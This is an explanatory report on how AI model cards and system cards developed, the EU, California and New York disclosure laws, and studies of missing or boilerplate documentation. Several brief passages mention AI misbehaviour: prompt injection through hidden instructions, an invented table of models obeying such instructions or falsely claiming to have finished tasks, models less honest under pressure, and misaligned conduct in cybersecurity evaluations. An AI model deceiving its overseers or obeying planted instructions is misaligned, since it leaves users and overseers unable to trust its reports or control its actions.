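Recomputing a score checks only part of a refusal, however. A borrower can confirm that a recent move lowered her score, but checking whether people who have just moved are really worse at repaying would take the repayment records of many borrowers. A German bank can also consider her income or feed the SCHUFA score into its own model, so she might find that all 12 numbers are correct and still not know why the bank turned her down.

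## How did AI developers come to publish model cards and system cards?

Lenders began giving reasons because the law required them to, and the regulator supplied a form. With AI, researchers proposed a format in 2018, developers adopted it voluntarily, and legislators began requiring parts of it several years later.

### A record of one or two pages

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) suggested that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a one- or two-page record with it. Most of the researchers worked at Google. People usually date the proposal to 2019, when they presented it at a conference in Atlanta.

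AI developers began publishing model cards and system cards in response to faults discovered only after models were in use. As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made errors disproportionately often on darker-skinned women. Buyers had been given little or no documentation of how well the systems worked or for whom.

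The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under intended use, a developer should also list unsuitable uses, with entries as specific as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word).

The central demand is that developers report test results separately for different groups of people, for combinations of those groups, and for different conditions, such as the equipment that recorded the input. Mitchell and colleagues show why combinations matter with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men in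 factory jobs.

The same thing can happen in a test of a model. In this invented example, a developer tests a face detector on 1,000 photographs:

| Group | Faces tested | Faces missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Darker-skinned men | 450 | 9 | 2% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 450 | 9 | 2% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| **Everyone** | **1,000** | **34** | **3.4%** |

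The detector misses nearly a third of darker-skinned women, but only a breakdown by both gender and skin tone shows this. The error rate looks tolerable for women overall and for darker-skinned people overall, at 4.8 percent each.

Medicine already had a similar rule. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring companies to break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender. Mitchell and colleagues could not compel developers to use model cards, and their proposal left developers a lot of discretion. Developers could adapt the sections to the model and keep proprietary training techniques secret. The researchers also accepted that describing the training data might be impossible. A companion proposal, "Datasheets for Datasets", covered the data in a separate document.

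The researchers hoped that many kinds of people would read the cards, including policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the information to seek a remedy.

### A template on a website

Model cards spread mainly through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The site adopted the format after the format's inventors moved there from Google, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Each card is a text file with a header for structured information about the model, which software can read, and the developer writes the rest as ordinary prose. The standard template's sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional.

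In January 2026, Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on the site. The contents of the cards varied considerably. Developers stated a licence for 425 of the models, but gave or linked to a policy on acceptable uses for only 106.

The main readers of model cards also changed. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) points out that people who use models from these sites are often developers looking for something to build into their own products. A developer choosing between two models wants to know their licences and test scores. Someone the finished product treats unfairly may never learn which model it contains, let alone find the model's card.

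### Why the cards grew into reports

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model has one task, so what counts as an error is fairly clear. A chatbot can write software, discuss an illness or help plan a crime, and no short table of error rates would cover all of that. Its behaviour also depends on filters and other safeguards the developer adds around the model. OpenAI published what it called a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, and another for GPT-4 in 2023. Other large developers now publish similar reports.

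Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, shows why a card needs to describe safeguards as well as the model. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, and its safeguards stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is limited to approved users.

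Much of the executive summary is about catastrophic risks. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. It also assesses whether the model could speed up AI research, and says outside tests by METR, an AI safety research group, produced consistent findings. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", having become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

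Other parts are closer to a product manual. Anthropic warns that Fable's filters will block some harmless requests, less often than the previous version's filters but more often than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

Anthropic released version 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the new card, outlines the card's numbered sections. They begin with a summary of training and continue with catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, safeguards, and safety when the model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. The last of these includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The card also assesses the model's own welfare, a topic that the 2018 proposal did not include.

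OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is about 28,000 words long, or 56 pages at 500 words a page, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards. Free Systems highlights the model's results in advanced mathematics and unfamiliar games, and notes that it left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. The site covers 28 models from nine developers. OpenAI released nine of them between April 2025 and September 2026, so it has been describing a new model about every two months.

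Bias gets much less attention in these reports than in the original proposal. In the Fable 5.1 summary, it is one of several topics in Anthropic's standard safety tests, alongside user wellbeing and compliance with the company's usage policy. The change partly reflects what the models can do, since newer models could help someone build a weapon and a smile detector can't. But it also means that a modern system card can be fifty times as long as a model card and still not show how well the model works for different groups of people, which was the original purpose of model cards.

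### Four legal duties

By late 2026 the European Union and California required some of this documentation, and New York was about to. The EU's rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The two state laws apply to "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the table, a large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million.

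| | EU model documentation | EU training-data summary | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must provide it | Most providers, with an exception for many open-source models | All providers, including open-source ones | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | The same |
| Who receives it | Companies building on the model; regulators on request | The public | The public | The public |
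| Format | Optional form | Compulsory template | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The same, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

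The largest companies could face much higher fines in Europe than in California. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million in Europe, but $1 million for a violation in California. Legislators cut the maximum in California's bill from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

### The EU's form and template

The optional form is part of a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to document each model before putting it on the EU market, keep the document up to date, and save old versions until ten years after the model's release. When companies that build on the model ask further questions, signatories must normally answer within 14 days.

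The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has boxes to tick, numbers to fill in and spaces for short descriptions. It recommends 20 words on the model's architecture, 200 on its intended uses and 400 on how the developer trained it. A developer that followed all the recommended lengths would write about 3,000 words, roughly a ninth the length of OpenAI's card.

Different readers get different amounts of detail. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can ask for the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) to two significant figures. National regulators and companies that build on the model get only a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. The AI Office can also ask how much computation the training took, a figure those companies don't get. Officials must justify each request and keep the answers confidential. The code only encourages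 developers to consider publishing some of the information.

The form has no field for test results. The code covers the assessment of the most advanced models in a separate chapter on safety and security.

The training-data summary is public. Its main purpose is to help people enforce their rights, for example by letting a publisher find out whether a developer used its website. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the developer must name large public datasets and list the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped, by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. The developer must also disclose whether it trained the model on users' data or on the output of other AI models.

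A publisher whose site is just outside the top 10 percent won't find it on the list. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains, but they don't have to. If a developer has licensed material from its owners, the template requires it only to tick yes and give the type of content, such as text or video. Developers report the amount of training text by choosing one of three size ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could tick the same box even if one used 10,000 times as much text as the other.

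### The state transparency reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every report must include information that could fit on one page: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

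Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took to follow their own published safety framework. Under this law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a biological weapon attack. Anthropic's executive summary for Fable 5.1 already contains much of this information, including METR's involvement.

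Legislators wrote in the bill that developers' voluntary reports were not all consistent or sufficient, and that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". They standardized the topics but did not create a form or say how detailed a summary must be. Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release could endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they remove as far as they safely can.

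Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the section on penalties applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish the basic report.

New York nearly took a different approach from California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it into line with California's law. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's list of contents for the transparency report almost word for word.

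New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks. Large developers will have to register with the office, pay a share of its costs, and tell it who owns them. The office can also add reporting requirements, so it could eventually specify how much detail the reports must contain.

Both state laws face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025, in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't overturn a state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress.

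None of the four duties requires developers to report separate results for different groups, which was the central demand of the 2018 proposal. The closest is a space in the EU form where developers describe, in a recommended 200 words, how they looked for bias in their training data. Only regulators can ask to see that description.

### What protection the standard forms give

A lender that properly completes the sample credit form has complied with the duty to give reasons. Under a similar-sounding clause in California's law, a developer that puts the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", is "deemed in compliance" with the reporting requirement. New York's law has the same clause.

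This is a safe harbour for the format only. Developers can keep publishing system cards instead of writing a separate report, but the cards must still include the required information. The safe harbour does not protect materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which both laws prohibit separately. That ban exempts statements that developers made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

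Signing the EU code gives a developer weaker protection. The European Commission has confirmed that companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for companies that meet harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

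Even so, most of the best-known Western developers have signed. The Commission's page lists 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

The training-data template gives no such protection, since every provider has to use it. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled it in correctly and order corrections, but it won't check whether the developer trained its model on a particular book or article. A publisher that suspects a summary omits its work has to pursue the matter itself.

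## Are model cards and system cards turning into boilerplate?

A model card can fail its readers in three ways. The developer may leave out something they need, report it in a form that nobody can compare with other cards, or describe it in boilerplate, meaning words that would fit almost any model.

Suppose three developers publish translation models that sometimes get drug doses wrong. The table gives an invented example of each fault.

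| Fault | What the card has under "Limitations" | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | Nothing | Writing the section |
| Generic content | "Translations may sometimes be inaccurate" | Naming the texts the model gets wrong, and how often |
| Content that can't be compared | "4 percent of drug doses wrong in our in-house test" | Publishing the test, or using a shared one |

A hospital choosing between these models would learn about the doses from only one card, and it couldn't tell whether 4 percent was better or worse than the other two models would do. The remedies can also conflict. If a website required the section, the developer who wrote nothing might just copy the sentence about inaccurate translations, which would fill the gap with boilerplate.

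### What developers leave out

Researchers have mostly counted missing content, which is the easiest fault to measure. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the findings: quality varied a lot, and developers often omitted the evaluation and limitations sections or left them incomplete. That analysis is now mainly of historical interest because the site has grown so much. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models there, about 60 percent of them added since the start of 2025.

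A smaller study from December, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), found a similar pattern. It rated 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65 percent at least mentioned safety evaluation, 60 percent bias and fairness, and 20 percent interpretability, which is how far people can understand the model's workings. Developers who mentioned safety or bias rarely went into depth, so some of the content counted here was generic. With only 100 cards, chance alone could move a figure of 60 percent by about 10 points either way, even if the sample was random.

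Mamirov and colleagues also built an automatic scorer and ran it on 50 models for less than $3 in total. A search tool collected public documents about each model, and three language models voted on how well those documents covered each topic. The biggest gap was in tests for deceptive behaviour, where the models lost 148 of a possible 200 points. Some of that loss may be harmless, because the 50 included vision models, and a deception test makes little sense for a model that only labels photographs. The search tool may also have missed some documents.

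Model cards are probably least complete for models that few people use. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that cards for the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a median of 451 words, compared with about 230 to 240 for unpopular ones. A good card may attract users, or developers may document a model more carefully once it has them. Still, most of the heavily downloaded models in Chae and colleagues' sample lacked a policy on acceptable uses.

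### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much information each company leaves out. A company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as the wages it pays people who prepare training data. The disclosure can be in any public document, including a model card or system card.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40 |
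| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Who compiled the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |

The researchers made the test harder in 2025, so the drop that year doesn't necessarily mean that companies became less open. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies had been earning points for useless statements. Under the old indicators, a developer could get credit for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same document in both years could therefore lose the point.

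The rise in 2024 isn't a clean measure either, because *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports instead of having researchers search for public information. The companies responded by publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

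Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it still had one of the three highest scores. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Meta submitted its own report in both years, so a change in who compiled the information can't explain the drop. The new indicators might explain it if Meta had earned many of its old points on indicators that became stricter. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost only 2 to 6 points each.

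The differences between companies are much larger than the changes in the average. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Seven of the best-known developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 36.

A company's rank also depends on which disclosures a study scores. In the same month that xAI tied for last place on the Index, Mamirov and colleagues put it among the best developers, with a score of about 80 percent. Disclosures about safety tests and critical risks made up 45 percent of their marks. The Index also covers training data, computing power and how people use the model, and xAI earned almost nothing for the resources behind its model. The two studies may also have scored different xAI models. Calling a disclosure missing is therefore partly a judgement about what readers need.

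### Filled fields with little in them

Counting filled sections can make documentation look better than it is. Erfan and colleagues measured this in July 2026 with AI bills of materials, machine-readable lists of what went into a model, such as its datasets and licence. They used a free tool to build one from the page of each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and usable records.

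The description field was filled in for 99.99 percent of the records, but only 211 records, or 0.22 percent, had a meaningful description instead of placeholder text. The tool's completeness score hid the problem. It gives 20 of its 100 points for basic fields, such as a serial number, that appeared in every record, and no record scored below 46.6.

These figures describe the tool's output, and the developers' own cards may be better. The tool found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 records, yet Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 headings in a much smaller sample. The tool was presumably searching in the wrong places, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its method may have affected which fields were empty. Their result is strong evidence that a filled-in field can be worthless, but weak evidence about how many developers write useful descriptions.

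### Cards written by language models

Language models could fill many of the gaps by writing cards automatically. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested this on 48 popular models that already had good cards. They gave a language model each model's research paper and technical files and asked it to write a card in Mitchell and colleagues' format. Twenty-six of the 48 cards were entirely correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate section.

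The paper mattered most to the quality of the generated card, while configuration files made little difference. That limits how much automation can help neglected models, since only 13.5 percent of the records in Erfan and colleagues' study linked to a paper. The generated cards were least like the human-written ones in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

Zhang and colleagues found that cards drafted by language models are a likely source of new boilerplate. They had three different language models independently draft cards for 2,541 models and datasets, using papers, code pages and Hugging Face pages. The drafts were especially alike in fields such as ethical considerations. This was mostly because the sources contained too little on the subject for the drafts to be specific, not because the language models had found the same facts.

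The researchers then tested other language models on writing cards from the papers alone. Two of them filled a similar share of the fields they should have filled in model cards:

| Language model | Share of expected fields filled | Quality score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 73% | 3.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 79% | 4.55 |

A website that checked only for empty fields would detect little difference between them. Three other language models gave the quality scores, so the exact figures are less reliable than scores from a panel of human experts would be. But the scores, like the placeholder descriptions, support the conclusion that someone has to read a field to know whether it is any good.

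### Results that can't be compared

A card can be complete and specific but still hard to compare with another, partly because layouts differ. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, including 52 for evaluation and 8 for the licence. Software can fix much of this. When Toma and colleagues had a language model move the text of their 48 cards under standard headings, the median card lost only 4.5 percent of its individual facts.

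Test results are a harder problem because a score depends on how the tester ran the test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, trace GPT-5's score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to one part of a particular version, MATH-500. Someone who saw only "MATH" might compare that score with one from different questions. Scores also depend on settings such as the wording of the prompt and how much randomness the tester allowed in the model's answers.

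Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5 percent of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold about half the time.

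These figures cover leaderboards, research papers and company blogs as well as cards, so they don't measure the quality of cards alone. But where developers and outsiders had both reported the same result, outsiders gave the settings in 16.6 percent of cases and developers never did.

### System cards across releases

The largest developers' system cards have plenty of content. In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected 22 model and system cards for the Free Systems site (*Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, 2026). The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or about two hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Anthropic's were the longest on average.

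Length doesn't make the cards comparable. Campsie and colleagues found that some concentrate on what a model can do and others on safety, and that some have dozens of numerical tests while others have only a few. Two developers that report the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or amounts of computing effort. The five documents from 2025 that Mamirov and colleagues compared also differed in emphasis:

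| Developer and model | Subjects that stood out |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4.5 | Risks when the model acts as an agent, interpretability, the model's own welfare |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, sustainability, safety tests |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, safeguards, fine-tuning |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Outside testers' attempts to break the model, biological and cyber risks, deception |
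| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to attack, dangerous uses |

Topics may be more stable within one company's cards. Anthropic's November 2026 card for Fable and Mythos 5.2 still covers agents and model welfare. That makes it easier to follow one developer's models over time than to choose between two developers.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Campsie and colleagues point out that once the leading models all score near the maximum, a slightly higher score is little indication of how much better a model is. A developer that switches to a harder test gives readers more useful information about the new model but makes it harder to compare with the old one.

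No published study seems to have measured how much text developers repeat from one system card to the next. The closest evidence comes from model cards. Toma and colleagues kept only one card per organisation because cards from the same organisation often share a structure and writing style, and cards for related models are often quite similar.

If a developer runs the same test on two models, it should describe the test in the same words, so that readers can see that only the result has changed. Repetition becomes boilerplate when the developer also repeats its interpretation of the result, even though the result is different. To find out how often this happens, a researcher could mark every passage repeated in two successive cards and check whether the facts behind it had changed.

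At least one important judgement changed with the facts. Anthropic rated catastrophic risk for Fable and Mythos 5.1 as "low rather than very low". This was a small change in wording, but a regular reader would learn something from it because the wording is standard.

### A card that exposed a weakness

The strongest counter-example is the card OpenAI published in November 2026 for a child-safety image classifier. The classifier estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, so investigators and websites can find material that isn't already in their databases. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) praised OpenAI for publishing evaluation details in a field where the few available classifiers had been opaque.

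The card gives separate results by estimated age, race and sex. OpenAI's main signal flagged about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups in the card. If the test images are typical of real cases, the system could leave Black children less protected.

No other developer could copy that passage into its own card, because it describes a specific failure of one model. It also gives the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for in 2018. Margaret Mitchell, who led that proposal, was among those who praised OpenAI's card. They had already campaigned for such cards, so their praise isn't surprising, but the figures are useful regardless.

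A buyer still can't tell from the card whether a rival classifier would be better. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other developers of these classifiers don't publish cards, so nobody knows whether their models have smaller or larger gaps. OpenAI also had an easier job here than with a chatbot, whose errors are much harder to define and count.

### Drift or uneven quality?

The evidence shows that the quality of cards is uneven, but it doesn't show that cards in general have become more generic over time. The large study from 2024, the 100 cards from December 2025 and the records from July 2026 can't be compared to establish a trend, because the researchers used different samples and scored different things. The Transparency Index covers three years, but its indicators, companies and methods changed during that time.

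The best evidence that model cards are becoming boilerplate comes from Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* examines 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traces which ones were built from others. A third of the models had no card. Cards tended to be shorter for derived models than for their parents, and developers of derived models relied more on templates and automatically generated text.

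This is drift from one model to its descendants, not from one year to the next. Someone who makes a small change to a well-documented model might reasonably write a short card and link to the original. But the average card could get worse as derived models multiply. Suppose cards for original models average 800 words and cards for derived models average 200. If derived models grow from half of the total to 90 percent, the average card shrinks from 500 words to 260, even though cards of each kind are as long as before.

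The largest developers may even be moving away from boilerplate. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation, and today's system cards are far longer than the original model cards. But a longer card can contain more boilerplate as well as more facts, and word counts don't distinguish between them.

The Index team could score the companies' 2024 reports, which it already has, against the 2025 indicators to separate the effect of the harder test from a real change in what companies disclose. That would still measure only missing content. To measure generic content, someone would have to read the same developers' cards over several years and check whether the descriptions of risks and limitations changed when the test results did.

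## Which lessons from credit hold for AI documents, and which do not?

Credit notices suggest at least five lessons for model cards and system cards. The lessons about choosing what to report and keeping records hold up best. Those about using templates and serving several readers hold in part. The lesson about legally protected forms hardly applies yet, because no AI rule gives legal protection for using particular sentences, as the credit rules do.

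### When the law protects a form

Lenders copied the Federal Reserve Board's stock reasons partly because the law protected those who used them properly. This copying depended on both ready-made wording and a legal benefit for using it, and AI rules so far offer only one or the other. California's SB 53 lets a developer meet the reporting requirement with a system card but provides no standard wording. The EU's training-data template has ready-made answers, such as size ranges, but every provider must use it, and using it gives no legal protection.

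New York's new office can add reporting requirements, and smaller developers might ask it for a sample report. If the office published one and accepted copies of it as compliant, a line such as "may generate harmful content" could become a stock phrase, like "insufficient credit references" in credit denials.

Developers already write that line without any legal protection. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections on Hugging Face often rely on such broad disclaimers, without describing the tests, the failures the developer saw or the conditions in which safeguards weaken. Vague text is easy to write and hard to disprove, and that seems to be enough reason for developers to use it.

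Software licences are a closer parallel to the credit forms. Of the 500 popular models in the same study, 286 used Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard open-source licences that lawyers know well. Chae and colleagues argue that these licences grant such broad rights that a developer can't effectively ban dangerous uses. Models that had an acceptable-use policy generally came with custom terms, such as Meta's Llama licence. So a developer who picks a familiar licence may also be deciding what to tell users about misuse, though some probably pick an open licence because they don't want restrictions.

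### Choosing what to report

Luis Ortega's main reason changed with the lender's baseline, although the available sentences stayed the same. A developer makes a similar choice when it decides which results to put in a system card's summary. In this invented example, it has room for one weakness:

| Test | Failures, previous model | Failures, new model | Developer's own limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a harmful request | 2% | 4% | 5% |
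| Obeys instructions hidden in a web page | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Falsely claims to have finished a task | 9% | 8% | 20% |

The summary could truthfully be about any of three problems, depending on the rule for choosing what to report. It will be about harmful requests if the rule is to report whatever got worse, hidden instructions if the rule is to report whatever exceeds the limit, and false claims if the rule is to report the most common failure.

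Anthropic's summary for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes bad news. Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's recent models did, and that it was less honest under pressure. But the summary has no stated rule for which results belong in it, so a reader can't tell whether the results on an omitted topic were good.

Thresholds raise the same problem. A lender that uses a scorecard has a pass mark, but it is unclear what score would put a model over Anthropic's higher biology threshold. For the November card on version 5.2, teams of experts used the model to work on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with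 Anthropic that the model had not reached the threshold, but wanted to know what score would have. He describes these judgements as "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

The choice of rule therefore matters at least as much for system cards as for credit notices. Credit regulators approved two baselines and banned lenders from leaving out a principal reason. AI developers have no comparable rule for their summaries.

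Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a non-profit that works with companies and campaign groups, proposes a materiality rule borrowed from financial reporting. Under this rule, a company should disclose a fact if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. The company should also leave out immaterial details, even if a reporting standard has a place for them, because they can bury the important ones. A completeness score encourages companies to include those details because it rewards every filled field.

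The draft covers companies' financial, sustainability and responsible-AI reports rather than system cards. It groups disclosures under governance, strategy, risk and opportunity management, and metrics and targets. Its suggested questions are concrete, such as what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses of AI and what kind of problem triggers the board's attention. The draft followed a review of reporting by 50 of the world's largest companies, described in Partnership on AI's *Companies Are Using AI More Than Ever*. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* argues that companies mainly need guidance on applying existing standards, and the group doesn't propose a new one.

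Materiality has the same weakness as "principal" in credit law, because the company that writes the report also decides what qualifies. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, examined more than 7,800 AI-related filings in which US companies reported significant events to investors. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. Companies may have had more good news than bad, but filings meant to keep investors informed should include some of both. Strauss and colleagues want the securities regulator to define a material AI risk and add a separate item for AI incidents, which would leave companies less to decide.

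### Who writes the template

A lender can add little to the reason codes a score vendor supplies because it doesn't know the scoring formula, but an AI developer knows its own model. If the EU template asks only for a size range for training data, the developer can still publish the exact number of tokens. The template therefore sets a minimum, and the developer decides how much more to disclose.

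An optional template can have little effect. Every developer on Hugging Face can use the same model card template, yet Chae and colleagues found that the cards' style clustered by developer. Cards from Meta and Google used more safety-related terms than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models. A model's popularity explained less than 1 percent of the variation, so having more users apparently doesn't push developers to write more about safety.

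The lesson from credit applies better when the template is compulsory, or when a government decides how much detail is enough. California still has to make that decision. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists the level of detail in developers' safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. Most of FICO's standard statements have hardly changed in more than a decade, which supports the report's concern.

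International bodies are also supplying templates. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which developers can report how they manage risk. *Inside AI risk management* is the first in an OECD series analysing reports made under the framework's second version. One aim is to make developers' safety measures comparable, which is difficult when each developer designs its own report.

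### Records behind the statements

A bank examiner can test a stated reason only if the lender kept the file. Developers' corrections are the best evidence that records matter for system cards too. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had rated alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later section. It also admitted describing a change to one benchmark's grading that it had not yet made when it ran the published tests.

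Any careful reader could have noticed the conflicting ratings, but finding the grading error required knowing how Anthropic had graded those runs. In its card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic also corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. An outsider could check that account by reading the report.

Records matter even more when one card relies on another. In its July 24 card for Opus 5, Anthropic cited its earlier judgement that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and added that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. Less than six weeks later, it raised the rating to "low" for Fable 5.1 after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents might also be relevant to the older models, but someone who read only the July card would not know about them. A developer that recorded which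 cards depended on each judgement could find and update those cards.

Good records can't show whether a test measured the right thing. O'Shaughnessy describes Federal Reserve guidance that asked banks to document a model's data, design choices and assumptions, and to have it challenged by independent teams with enough influence to get it changed. Bank supervisors have since loosened that guidance. System cards provide much of the documentation but less of the independent challenge. Outside groups tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

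### One document for many readers

A short credit notice can't serve all of its purposes well, and system cards have even more varied readers. Partnership on AI sorts company documents by who uses them most:

| Document | Primary readers |
|---|---|
| Securities filings | Investors, regulators, insurers |
| Voluntary reports on responsible AI | Civil society and labour groups |
| Model cards and system cards | Regulators, business customers and developers, insurers, safety researchers |
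| Incident reports | Regulators, business customers and developers, insurers, safety researchers |

An incident report at least covers a specific failure, while a system card has to inform the same four groups about everything the model does. The group did not treat ordinary users and people affected by a model's decisions as a separate audience in its analysis, although Mitchell and colleagues had hoped in 2018 that affected people would read model cards.

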